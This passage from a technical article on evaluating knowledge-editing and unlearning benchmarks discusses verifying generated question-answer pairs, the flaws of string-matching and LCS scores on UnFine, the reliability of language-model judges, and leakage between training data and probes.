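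That model relied on its general biomedical knowledge rather than the source, so the check would fail on UnFine's counterfactual passages for the same reason as Xu and colleagues' blind test. Telling the checker to use only the passage helps, but a builder should test whether it follows this instruction. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) provides 144 small tests for models that judge answers against source texts. In some of them the source contains absurd information, and the judge should accept an answer that repeats it. Two popular evaluation tools failed many of the 144 tests even with GPT-4 as the judge. Current models probably do better, but the method is still useful. A builder can plant some absurd facts and known errors among the pairs and count how many the checker handles correctly.

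For an entailment check, the builder turns each question and answer into a statement, such as "Mira Kovan left the Tarn Institute because of a funding dispute", and a model decides whether the passage implies it, contradicts it or does neither. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian et al., 2024) describes how ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, uses such a model to decide whether cited texts support an answer. According to Muller and colleagues, ALCE's automatic scores correlate well with human judgement. An entailment check should accept "a funding dispute" and reject 1994 as the year of birth. But it should also accept "Elias founded the Tarn Institute", because that statement is true, so it won't detect that the question is ambiguous.

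To find that, the builder must test whether only one answer is correct. A model can list every answer the passage permits. For "Who founded the Tarn Institute?", these are Mira Kovan and Elias, so the builder can change the question to "With whom did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute?" *DRAGOn* (2025), which generates questions from news articles, includes such a test among several others. Its pipeline checks each pair for the expected entities, compares the pair with the structured facts behind it, and has a model rate it on eight criteria, including whether the passage is sufficient, whether the question depends on it, and whether the answer is correct and unique.

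People should also read a sample of the pairs, because a model that checks another model's work may share its mistakes. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), researchers checked 80 generated multiple-choice items by hand. Three had the wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct option, for an error rate of 7.5%. A model judge flagged five items, which was close to the right total, but only three of them were among the six the researchers had found. Because the sample was fairly small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

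### The five conditions in MTA-Agent

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, put several of these checks into a single prompt. They generate training questions for models that search the web, and they do it by chaining simple questions together, so that the answer to one question is the entity that the next one asks about. The verifying model receives the question, the answer, the entity, an excerpt from the source and the source's web address. It accepts the pair only if all five of these conditions hold:

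1. The answer is correct according to the excerpt.
2. The question contains the name of the entity.
3. Only one answer is possible.
4. The answer is stable over time.
5. Without the entity, the question no longer has a unique answer.

If a pair fails, the pipeline discards it and tries another source. For example, if the entity is Mira Kovan, the answer "1994" for her year of birth would fail the first condition, and the question "When was she born?" would fail the second. "What did Mira Kovan do?" has too many answers, and the answer to "Where does Mira Kovan work?" could change.

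The fifth condition is less useful for probes than for chains, where it stops a model from skipping a step. "In what year did Mira Kovan found the Tarn Institute?" is a good test of knowledge, but it would fail this condition because the institute was founded in 1994 whether or not the question mentions her. Anyone writing separate questions about single facts should drop the condition.

Peng and colleagues also describe letting the verifier search the web for evidence beyond the source. This helps when the facts are true, but a builder of a counterfactual benchmark has to turn web search off.

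While developing the pipeline, they labelled 100 generated pairs from each version and changed the prompts in response. In one version, 12% of the questions referred to "the context" or something else that the reader couldn't see. New instructions for generating and validating questions reduced this to 2%. Another 15% had an entity that changed identity along the chain, such as Newark in California becoming Newark in New Jersey. Adding a short description to each name reduced this to 3%.

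Three people then reviewed each of 444 finished chains. They found 97.7% of the final questions understandable but only 89.4% of the individual answers correct, even though the verifier's first condition is correctness.

### Repairing questions before rejecting them

Deleting every flawed pair is wasteful if a small change would fix the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a repair step to the pipeline behind WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The pipeline uses Gemini-2.5-Pro throughout. The model first selects an entity from the text, then writes a question whose only correct answer is that entity.

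The repair step uses two prompts. The first has the model check precision, meaning whether the question would lead somebody who knows the fact to give this particular answer. If it would, the model returns the question unchanged; otherwise, it makes the smallest change that solves the problem. For example, the answer to "Who produced the 2020 German romantic comedy film Isi & Ossi?" is Netflix, but "who" suggests a person, so the question becomes "Which company produced…". The model rejects a question if the only possible repair would reveal a substantial clue or require a complete rewrite.

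With the second prompt, the model removes unnecessary hints and may only delete words and make small grammatical fixes. For example, in a question about which "defending champion" team played the Detroit Red Wings in the 1966 Stanley Cup Finals, the model deletes "defending champion" because the phrase reveals that the team won the year before and doesn't help identify the match.

After the repairs, Gemini answers each question with the help of Google Search, and another prompt checks that answer for signs of ambiguity. This filter rejects the question if the answer asks for clarification, lists several possibilities or depends on the interpretation. It does not compare the answer with the expected one. If the Mira Kovan facts were real and on the web, a question that expected 1994 as her year of birth would pass, because the search would return a single clear answer, 1961. Calderon and colleagues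 partly protect against this error by choosing the answer from the text before they write the question, but a builder who copies only the filter would lack that protection.

WikiProfile also has a reverse question for each fact, which asks for the entity that the direct question names. WikiProfile drops a fact if any of its questions fails. Each percentage in the table is a share of the facts remaining at that point.

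| Step | Facts removed |
|---|---|
| Repair of the direct question | 45 of 5,000 |
| Search filter for the direct question | 10.6% |
| Attempt to write a reverse question | 2.2% |
| Repair of the reverse question | 3.6% |
| Check that the two questions form a valid and non-trivial pair | 31.5% |
| Search filter for the reverse question | 13.1% |
| Search filter for the reworded and in-context questions | 5.5% |

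Repairing the direct questions removed under 1% of them, and the search filter then removed over ten times as many. A model given only a question and its expected answer may rate the question as clear because it doesn't generate the other possible answers that a search finds.

Further limits on length left 2,200 facts. Calderon and colleagues then checked by hand the 237 facts with at least one question that four leading models all failed, since these were the most likely to be faulty, and removed 43. They also checked 50 facts where three of the four models had failed, and found three errors. This uses human reviewers efficiently, although for an editing benchmark the models would need the passage in the prompt.

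### How many faulty pairs remain

Filters can reject questions for reasons other than errors, so a rejection rate is not an error rate. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) reports that one filter removed 70–85% of the generated multiple-choice questions as too easy because all the models chose the same option. A separate filter for bad formatting and ambiguity removed another 10–15%.

A better measure is how often the filter agrees with people. *DKL* (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate question-answer pairs about two books on a scale of 1 to 10, and kept only the pairs rated 10. This cut the first set from 425 pairs to 313 and the second from 2,269 to 1,554. Even this threshold, the strictest possible, removed only about 71% of the badly formed pairs that people had identified.

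*RARE* (2026) has a more detailed comparison, for questions about financial, legal and patent documents. Eight researchers judged 480 items from two filtering stages, half of which the model had rejected. They agreed with 57.5% of the rejections at the first stage and 50.8% at the second, so the filters threw out almost as many good items as bad ones. Among the items the model had accepted, they found faults in 8 of 120 at the first stage and 12 of 120 at the second. The paper gives the share of missed faults as 4.2%, but that is out of all 480 items, including the rejected half. The rates among accepted items, 7% and 10%, are more relevant to somebody using the benchmark. *RARE* accepts losing good items in order to remove bad ones, which is reasonable as long as the filter doesn't remove some kinds of fact more than others.

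Filtering for difficulty adds the risk of keeping questions that look hard only because their expected answers are wrong. *pdfQA* (2026), a set of questions about PDF documents, tested for this by checking the pairs that had survived its filters, and found 88% entirely correct. In a separate random sample of 100 pairs from the final dataset, 91% were entirely correct. The same risk applies to an editing benchmark that keeps only the questions an unedited model gets wrong.

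*YourBench* had the largest human review, in which twenty annotators assessed about 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each. A question counted as valid only if it was clear, sensible and answerable from the source and the quotations. After filtering, an average of about 85% of questions were valid, but the rate varied considerably with the generator and reached 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini.

| Source | What people reviewed after automatic checks | Share without faults |
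|---|---|---|
| *YourBench* | About 2,000 questions | about 85% |
| *MTA-Agent* | Individual answers in 444 chains | 89.4% |
| *pdfQA* | 100 pairs | 91% |
| *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* | 80 multiple-choice items | 92.5% |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | 50 facts that three of four leading models failed | 94% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks and standards differ and the last sample was chosen to contain only suspicious cases, but a fault rate of around 5–15% after filtering seems typical for short answers. Longer answers can be much worse. In *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, human experts rewrote 80–100% of the reference answers that models had drafted for open-ended questions.

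Wang and colleagues publish no such figure for the pairs that GPT-4o wrote for UnFine. Their short passages and simple questions should reduce the number of faults, but string matching is a weaker filter than most of those above. If 10% of the pairs were faulty, even a model that made no factual errors might score only about 90. Faulty pairs would affect comparisons between editing methods less, because every method is tested on the same pairs. Still, the hit rates of the editing methods UnKE and AnyEdit on UnFine-MQ with Llama3-8B differ by only 0.74 points, and a gap that small could easily depend on which faulty answers each model happened to match. One person could probably review 200 randomly chosen pairs by hand in less than a day, which would give users of the benchmark a reasonable estimate of the fault rate.

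## Scoring a model's answers to the probes

The tested model answers the probes in its own words, so a scorer has to decide which answers are right. For UnFine, Wang and colleagues use string matching, which searches the output for pieces of the expected answer. The main alternative is to have another language model grade the answers. String matching takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

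### Extracting key phrases

Expected answers usually contain words that aren't part of the fact. If the expected answer is "a dispute over funding", a model that says "the dispute over funding" shouldn't lose credit for using "the" instead of "a". Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o reduce each expected answer to key phrases. They gave it the question, the answer and four worked examples, and told it to break the answer into the smallest standalone pieces of information, split lists into separate phrases, drop subjective language, and use only words from the answer.

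The instruction that GPT-4o remove adjectives and adverbs is risky because these words are often essential to the fact. If GPT-4o followed the instruction literally, it would shorten "national news outlets" to "news outlets", and a model that answered "local news outlets" would get credit. The worked examples keep such adjectives, so this may be rare.

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly separated facts from filler. They had GPT-4o label the words in TOFU's answers as factual or as grammatical, such as "is" and "the". When they spread the model's attention more evenly over the preceding text, the correct factual words became much less likely, while the grammatical ones changed less. An average over whole answers would have obscured this difference. Scoring this way requires the model's probability for each word, whereas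 a search for key phrases requires only the output.

### Two definitions of hit rate

Wang and colleagues give this formula for the hit rate (HR) of one answer:

> HR = number of key phrases that appear in the output ÷ total number of key phrases

This formula is in an appendix. The main text instead describes checking whether the output contains *all* the key phrases, which would score each answer 1 or 0.

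The two definitions give different scores to one of the paper's examples. After being edited with FABLE, Wang and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-7B answers the question about Kathy Saltzman's orchestras with one right name, the New York Philharmonic, and one wrong one, the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If each orchestra counts as one key phrase, the answer scores 0.5 under the formula and 0 under the description in the main text.

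The published scores probably follow the formula, since it is more precise than the definition in the main text. A scorer written from the main text would give lower scores whenever a model's answer is partly correct. The two definitions agree for answers with a single key phrase.

### Correct answers that lose credit

The formula counts a key phrase only if it is a *substring* of the output, with no gaps. But the key phrases GPT-4o extracted only had to be *subsequences* of the expected answer, which can skip words. In the prompt's example, "Local and national news outlets", the key phrase "national news outlets" is a substring of the expected answer, but "local news outlets" isn't. A model that gives the expected answer word for word therefore scores 0.5, while the clumsier "Local news outlets and national news outlets" would score 1.0.

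Differences in capitalization can also lower a model's score. The paper doesn't specify whether the search ignores case. Wang and colleagues' README gives a script for summarizing results, compute_score.sh, and anyone comparing new scores with the published ones should check how it handles capitals. The table shows the results for a model that repeats each of the prompt's four expected answers exactly.

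| Expected answer and output | Key phrases | HR, ignoring case | HR, case-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a decade. | over a decade | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| City council member and state representative. | city council member; state representative | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Local and national news outlets. | local news outlets; national news outlets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| His passion for journalism and his commitment to reporting on important issues. | passion for journalism; commitment to reporting on important issues | 1.0 | 1.0 |

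A perfect set of answers averages 0.875 if the search ignores case and 0.5 if it doesn't. Four examples are too few to tell how common the problem is in UnFine, but a builder can easily measure it by running the expected answers through the scorer as if a model had produced them. Any answer that scores below 1.0 has a faulty key phrase, and the average is the score a model would get by repeating the answer key.

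String matching also misses paraphrases, a more familiar weakness that that test doesn't detect. "He is passionate about journalism and committed to reporting on important issues" means the same as the last expected answer in the table, but it scores 0 because it contains neither key phrase. Long key phrases are especially likely to miss paraphrases because changing a single word breaks the match.

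### Longest-common-subsequence coverage

UnFine's other measure of single facts gives partial credit for individual words. Like ROUGE-L, it uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order:

> C_LCS = number of words in the LCS of the expected answer and the output ÷ number of words in the expected answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the expected answer "North Island of New Zealand" and the output "North of Zealand". The LCS is "North", "of", "Zealand", so C_LCS is 3/5, or 0.6.

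To find the LCS, a program stores the LCS length for every pair of beginnings of the two texts. If the last words of two beginnings match, it adds one to the length stored for the beginnings without those words. If they don't match, it drops the last word from one beginning or the other, whichever gives the greater length.

The output "Local and national news outlets" scores 1.0 on this measure because it contains every expected word in order. A case-sensitive comparison could still cost a word when a capital letter differs. The bigger problem is that every word counts equally, whether it is "of" or the name that makes the answer right:

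| Output | C_LCS | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| North of Zealand | 0.6 | no |
| South Island of New Zealand | 0.8 | no |
| New Zealand's North Island | 0.4 | yes |

The wrong island scores twice as high as the right one. With the orchestras, a completely wrong answer scores only slightly lower than a partly correct one. If the expected answer is "the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra" and the comparison ignores case, the answer with one correct orchestra scores 6/9, or 0.67. After editing with UnKE, the same model named the Los Angeles Philharmonic and the Boston Pops Orchestra, both wrong. That answer scores 5/9, or 0.56, because it matches the words "the", "Philharmonic", "and", "the" and "Orchestra". The averaged hit rate separates these answers much better, at 0.5 and 0.

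C_LCS therefore has a fairly high floor. On UnFine-UnKE, Llama3-8B scored 17.50 before any editing, when its hit rate was 5.00. The measure is more useful for checking the hit rate than for replacing it. When an answer scores far higher on C_LCS than on hit rate, somebody should read it, because it could be a paraphrase, an answer with a badly extracted key phrase, or a wrong answer in similar words.

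Measuring similarity of meaning doesn't necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues also report a semantic similarity score, computed by converting both texts into lists of numbers with a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and comparing the lists. On UnFine-CF with Llama3-8B, FT-L, which trains selected layers directly on the new text, has a slightly higher similarity score than UnKE (30.12 against 29.22), but its hit rate is over 12 points lower (20.27 against 32.64). In the paper's example about Saltzman, FT-L's answer is garbled and repeats the word "composer". Text probably gets a high similarity score for being on the right topic, which is not enough for a factual question.

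### Wrong answers that get full credit

Neither hit rate nor C_LCS penalizes extra words. If a model replied to every question about Mira Kovan by reciting the whole invented passage, its output would always contain "Lund", "1961", "chemist", "1994" and "dispute over funding". The model would get full marks on both measures for all five probes without answering any of the questions.

The right phrase can also appear in a denial. "Mira Kovan was born in Malmö, not in Lund" contains "Lund" and scores 1.0. A list of guesses such as "Lund, Malmö or Uppsala" also scores 1.0.

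Recitation is a realistic concern in model editing, because the edit trains the model to produce the passage. It can't have been common for UnKE on UnFine, because UnKE's hit rate was 20.55%, and a model that recited the passage every time would have a hit rate near 100%, apart from badly extracted phrases. But a method that makes a model recite more often could still gain an unfair advantage.

Limiting output length, as Wu and colleagues did with a 20-word cap, prevents most recitation. A builder can also score each answer against the key phrases of the *other* questions about the same passage. A model that recites will mention nearly all of these phrases, while one that answers the question should rarely mention them. Neither safeguard handles denials, which need a reader or a grading model.

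### Why the same error matters differently in unlearning

A scorer that marks correct answers wrong makes an editing method look worse than it is. It makes an unlearning method look better, because the model seems to have forgotten facts that it can still state. A scorer that accepts wrong answers has the reverse effect and can hide successful unlearning.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, found that wrong answers on TOFU get undeserved credit under ROUGE-L, the word-sequence measure. A wrong answer often keeps the sentence structure of the true one and changes only the name or date. In their smallest test, the models had to forget two of the invented authors. The original Llama-3.2-1B, trained on all the authors, scored 0.93 on the 40 questions about these two. A model trained without any facts about the two still scored 0.40.

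GPT-4o therefore judged which of several candidate answers was closest in meaning to the model's output. The candidates were the true answer, the answer of the model trained without the authors, and some deliberately wrong versions. GPT-4o could also reject all of them. The true answer counted as forgotten if GPT-4o didn't choose it. By this measure, the original model had forgotten 5% of the answers and the model trained without the authors 78%. The remaining 22% may be lucky guesses, or cases where the true answer happened to be the closest candidate.

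### Grading with a language model

A grading model, often called a *judge*, usually receives the question, the expected answer and the tested model's output, and decides whether the output is correct. *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, has a good short instruction that the judge should accept answers with the same meaning as the expected answer and reject those that contradict it, leave out required information, add a substantive error or fail to answer.

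The expected answer is the most important part of the judge's prompt. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) compared judges with and without it on math problems that a program could grade correctly. The paper measured each judge's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the expected answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with it.

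Chandak and colleagues found the same pattern when people graded answers to 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, two difficult general benchmarks. When strong judges were not given the expected answer, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. When recent judges were given it, they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the study kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, so agreement would be lower on a probe set with ambiguous questions.

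### String matching and judges compared with people

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, provide the most direct comparison of scoring methods for short factual answers. They scored 998 answers to general-knowledge questions in several ways, and annotators labeled 400 of them by looking up the facts. The table uses the 384 answers that the annotators could classify as correct or incorrect, weighted to represent the full set. For graders that give partial credit, the percentages are average credit lost or gained.

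| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with an expected answer | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Output contains an expected answer | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Language-model judge, right or wrong | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |

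Exact match probably rejects so many correct answers because chat models tend to answer in full sentences. The test closest to UnFine's hit rate checks whether the output contains an expected answer. It missed 28% of the correct answers, so a low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. UnFine's hit rate could miss a smaller share, because its key phrases are shorter than full answers and often use the passage's wording, which edited models have learned to copy. It could also miss a larger share, because UnFine has only one set of phrases per question, while Feng and colleagues' questions come with lists of acceptable answers.

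The right-or-wrong judge was better than this test in both columns. It still missed almost 20% of the correct answers, often because the expected answers were incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues reduced these misses with FactForm, a grader that also consults Wikipedia when the output doesn't match an expected answer. FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit from correct answers and gave 7.3% to wrong ones.

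Grading answers against Wikipedia would be a bad idea for a counterfactual benchmark, because Wikipedia would support the old answer and the grader would mark a failed edit as a success. Even with true facts, outside evidence is unnecessary if the expected answers are good. The simple judge was more accurate than FactForm on the answers the original dataset had marked as correct.

Judges also outperformed word overlap in other studies. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which covers questions whose answers appear in a given text, F1 correlated with human judgments at 0.451 at most, while the weakest judge reached 0.653.

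Plain numbers are the main exception. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built from Korean exam questions, compared a judge with fixed rules on whole-number answers. They agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 outputs. The judge was more lenient than the rules in 351 cases and stricter in 132. However, the rules couldn't find a final answer in about a quarter of all the outputs, so requesting a fixed answer format helps even with numbers.

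### How reliable are the judges?

Several papers check their judges against human judgments, on different kinds of answers. The two closest to UnFine's probes are *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), whose short answers include some math, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), which uses questions generated from Wikipedia. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers legal questions, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) grades open answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.

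| Source | What the judge graded | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | 400 short answers | κ = 0.93 and 0.97 | κ = 0.95 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 200 comparisons of TOFU answers | 96% | – |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Short answers about Wikipedia topics | 92.0% | – |
| *SciEGQA* | 200 answers, by majority vote of the judges | 92.0%, κ = 0.80 | – |
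| *Beyond Case Law* | GPT-4o's legal answers | 88.3% | κ = 0.88 |
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 criteria for exam answers | 87.0% and 89.5%, κ = 0.64 and 0.69 | 94.5%, κ = 0.82 |

Judges seem to do best on short answers, which suggests they are suited to scoring probes, but the samples are small and the tasks differ in more than answer length.

The judges also err in different directions. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge was too strict on 10.8% of graded answers and too lenient on only 0.9%. For example, it could reject an answer as not specific enough when a person would have accepted it as consistent with the facts. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge mostly erred by accepting answers that people rejected. A builder therefore can't tell without checking whether a judge's score is too low or too high.

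Finer grades are harder for a model to assign accurately. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had people and models grade 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 68.7% of the answers, or 83.9% when correct and incomplete counted as the same grade. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on the three grades was 54.2% with the question in the prompt and 50.0% without it. If partial credit matters, it is probably better to ask the judge a yes-or-no question about each key phrase and average the results.

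A judge's grade can also depend on whether the expected answer or the output comes first, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a metric that averages two gradings, one in each order. Judges can also decline to grade. In Feng and colleagues' main test, GPT-6.1 Terra did so for 8–13% of the answers under the simpler prompts. In their earlier tests with another model, most of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct. Dropping such answers from the average could therefore lower the score, and counting them as wrong would lower it.

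Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a judge wrongly accepts vague answers or several answers at once, and this gap matters for edited models. Before trusting a judge, a builder should test it on recited passages, denials and lists of guesses and count how many it accepts.

### Grading errors can reverse a comparison

If a scorer made the same errors for every method, the ranking of the methods would mostly stay the same, but errors that differ between methods can reverse it. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues compared methods of estimating how confident a model should be in each of 141 answers. Under exact-match grading, the selected methods beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness. When humans graded the same answers, the selected methods were worse than stated confidence by 0.103.

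Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favoured low confidence. When Feng and colleagues repeated the study on new questions, the human grades again gave the opposite result, but the difference was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

A similar problem could affect comparisons between editing methods. If one method makes a model copy the passage and another makes it paraphrase, string matching will give the copying model a higher score, even if both models know the same facts. Small gaps between methods can also depend on the measure. On UnFine-UnKE, Wang and colleagues gave UnKE the same extra training questions as FABLE. UnKE then had the higher hit rate (54.11 against 53.31), but the two methods' C_LCS scores were practically identical (61.77 and 61.78).

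### Choosing a scorer

The choice depends mainly on how many ways there are to express the correct answer:

- For numbers, dates and names with one usual form, use string matching that ignores case and respects word boundaries. Limit the length of the output, and first confirm that the expected answers score 1.0.
- For reasons, methods, descriptions and names with common variants, use a judge that sees the question and the expected answer. In a counterfactual benchmark, instruct it to treat the expected answer as true.
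- For a mixed set, run string matching first and send every miss to the judge. If the outputs are long, or contain denials or several guesses, send the hits as well.

A judge is cheap enough that cost should rarely determine whether to use one. Feng and colleagues paid about $0.0008 per answer, so judging five probes on each of 1,000 passages would cost about $4 per tested model.

People should check any scorer by grading a sample of perhaps 200 answers, drawn separately from those the scorer accepted and those it rejected, and from each method under comparison. In an unlearning study, the rejected answers deserve the most attention, because a correct answer among them shows that the model hasn't forgotten that fact.

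## Leakage between source, training data and probes

A model can answer a probe correctly without having the knowledge the probe should test. *Leakage* is any way this can happen. A question may reveal an answer, or the model may guess it. An editing method may have trained on similar questions, and a published test set can end up in the training data of later models. Each of these problems needs its own check. Training on similar questions has by far the largest effect on UnFine's published results.

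### Questions that give answers away

One probe can contain the answer to another. "When did Mira Kovan, born in 1961, found the institute?" is a fair question about the founding year, but it includes her year of birth, which another probe asks for. Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents the model from copying the date from an earlier question, but it doesn't help when a question contains its own answer.

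Dahal and colleagues' filter for GONE only detects exact copies of the expected answer in the question, so it misses small changes of form. For example, "In which subject did the chemist Mira Kovan train?" would pass because it contains "chemist" rather than the expected answer, "chemistry". The filter also compares each question only with its own answer, so it would accept the question that mentions 1961.

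Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use stricter rules in *CO-LMLM*. They train small language models to look facts up in an external store instead of memorizing them, which requires training texts with a question about each fact. They instruct the generator to use only information that comes before the answer in the text, and not to reveal or strongly imply the answer to any later question. For example, "Who won the 2018 World Cup hosted by Russia?" breaks the second rule if the year and the host country are answers to later questions. If two facts can each be identified only through the other, the generator asks about the rarer one and skips the other.

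Feldman and colleagues tested how well this works by having Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles and by examining several of the articles by hand. Claude found 189 faulty annotations. Of these, 7.4% revealed later information and 1.1% revealed the answer itself, or about 16 questions in all, 2% of the 790. One question was what position Arun Kumar Sharma held "before becoming a reader", although the text mentions his readership only later. The 2% rate is low, considering that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters wrote the questions after training on examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

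The order rule suits a model that reads a text from start to finish but is too weak for a test set. In the passage, Mira Kovan's birth comes before the founding of her institute, so the rule would allow the question that mentions 1961. Another instruction in the same prompt, to include only the context needed to identify the subject, should exclude that question.

A builder can find most of these leaks by searching every question for the key phrases of every answer about the same passage. Five probes require 25 comparisons. Someone should read the matches before deleting anything, because a question may need to name the Tarn Institute to make sense.

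String matching can't find hints that are worded differently. To find those, the builder can ask the unedited model each question twice, once alone and once after the other four questions without their answers. If the model does clearly better the second time, the other questions are probably helping.

### Answers that the model knows or can guess

Before editing, Llama3-8B's hit rates range from 5.00 on UnFine-UnKE to 25.88 on UnFine-MQ. Qwen2.5-7B's are similar, at 3.93 on UnFine-UnKE, 16.83 on UnFine-CF and 22.94 on UnFine-MQ.

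These baselines are large enough to mislead anyone who reads only the scores after editing. The unedited Llama3-8B scores 20.22 on UnFine-CF, about the same as the UnKE-edited model's 20.55 on UnFine-UnKE. The direct-training method FT-L scores higher on UnFine-MQ (18.16) than MEMIT does on UnFine-UnKE (12.51). But compared with the unedited model on the same test set, FT-L scores 7.72 points lower and MEMIT scores 7.51 points higher.

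Builders can test for this kind of leakage by running every probe on the unedited model, as Wang and colleagues did. Comparing the results probe by probe is better still. If a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly before an edit and 35 afterwards, it may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 20. Builders can distinguish these cases by reporting both the share of previously failed probes that the model now answers correctly and the share of previously correct answers that it lost.

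In unlearning, a model can sometimes use the data it is supposed to keep to guess a fact it is supposed to forget. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found this in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They tested a reference model trained on TOFU without the authors to be forgotten. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about those authors, against about 8 on comparable new questions. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a lower loss means a higher probability.) Yang and Yeung attribute the difference to style, because the other authors' answers make the missing ones easier to predict.

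This means even perfect unlearning wouldn't make TOFU's facts look completely unfamiliar. When Yang and Yeung required the forgotten facts to look as unfamiliar as new ones, all 16 unlearned models failed in each of three runs. A fairer target is the score of a model that was never trained on the forgotten facts.

Such a reference model is often unavailable, so Yang and Yeung suggest a substitute. They put the supporting evidence for a fact in the prompt of the original model, which has learned none of the facts, and measure its loss on that fact. If this loss is nearly as low as that of the model trained on the fact, the fact is easy to infer and makes a poor probe. In an experiment where they controlled how strongly the retained data implied each fact, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the trained model and the reference.

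### Surface cues in multiple-choice questions

Probes are easier to guess when they list possible answers. A builder might make each probe a choice between the expected answer and a false one, because choices are easy to score. If the true and false answers differ in style, a model can then pick the true one without having learned the fact.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, demonstrated this on TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark about common misconceptions. Its current version offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. Namjoo and colleagues reduced every answer to six features:

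- the number of negations
- whether the answer starts with one
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- their average length
- the proportion of distinct words

A simple classifier, logistic regression, then used only these features to separate true answers from false ones. It was right 68.9% of the time on questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

Negation was the most useful cue, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, since the correct response to a misconception is often a denial. But a model that simply prefers denials will still look more truthful on the benchmark than it is.

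A stronger classifier can score higher, but its success is harder to interpret. Chandak and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen3-4B to pick the true answer without seeing the question, and it was right 83% of the time. A language model may recognize a true statement from its knowledge of the world, which a classifier that uses only six counts and ratios cannot do.

Other benchmarks are much worse. In HaluEval QA, false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the same six features rank a randomly chosen correct answer and false answer in the right order 97.3% of the time. The figure is 82.1% for MedHallu, whose false answers come from a language model, and length explains only part of it. A probe set could easily have the same problem if its expected answers are short phrases from a passage and a generator invents the alternatives.

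To clean a benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues score each pair of answers by how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern. Their program removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier and repeats this until the classifier does little better than chance. It then restores any removed pairs that don't push the classifier's performance back over the limit. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 of the 790 questions.

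Losing 40% of the questions is a serious drawback. For probes about names and dates, it is probably better to write false answers in the same form as the true ones, such as "Malmö" for "Lund", and then run the classifier as a check. UnFine avoids the problem because its questions are open-ended and give the tested model no candidate answers.

### FABLE's training questions

FABLE, the editing method that Wang and colleagues published with the UnFine benchmark, trains on short questions about the same passages that UnFine tests. GPT-4o writes these questions and their answers with the sentence-by-sentence pipeline. FABLE's first stage adjusts layers 4, 5 and 6 of the model so that it gives the short answer to each training question. The second stage adjusts layer 7 so that the model gives the whole passage in response to the general question, with a penalty for changing its responses to the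 short questions.

The other methods in Wang and colleagues' main comparison train only on the general question and the passage. FABLE could therefore benefit from its design, its additional training material, or both. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues gave the same pairs to UnKE and to AnyEdit, which edits a passage in chunks. They also removed each stage of FABLE in turn. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on UnFine-UnKE.

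| Method | Trained to answer short questions | Passage ROUGE-L | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | no | 93.39 | 20.55 |
| UnKE with the pairs | yes | 92.12 | 54.11 |
| AnyEdit | no | 90.34 | 23.69 |
| AnyEdit with the pairs | yes | 17.71 | 41.31 |
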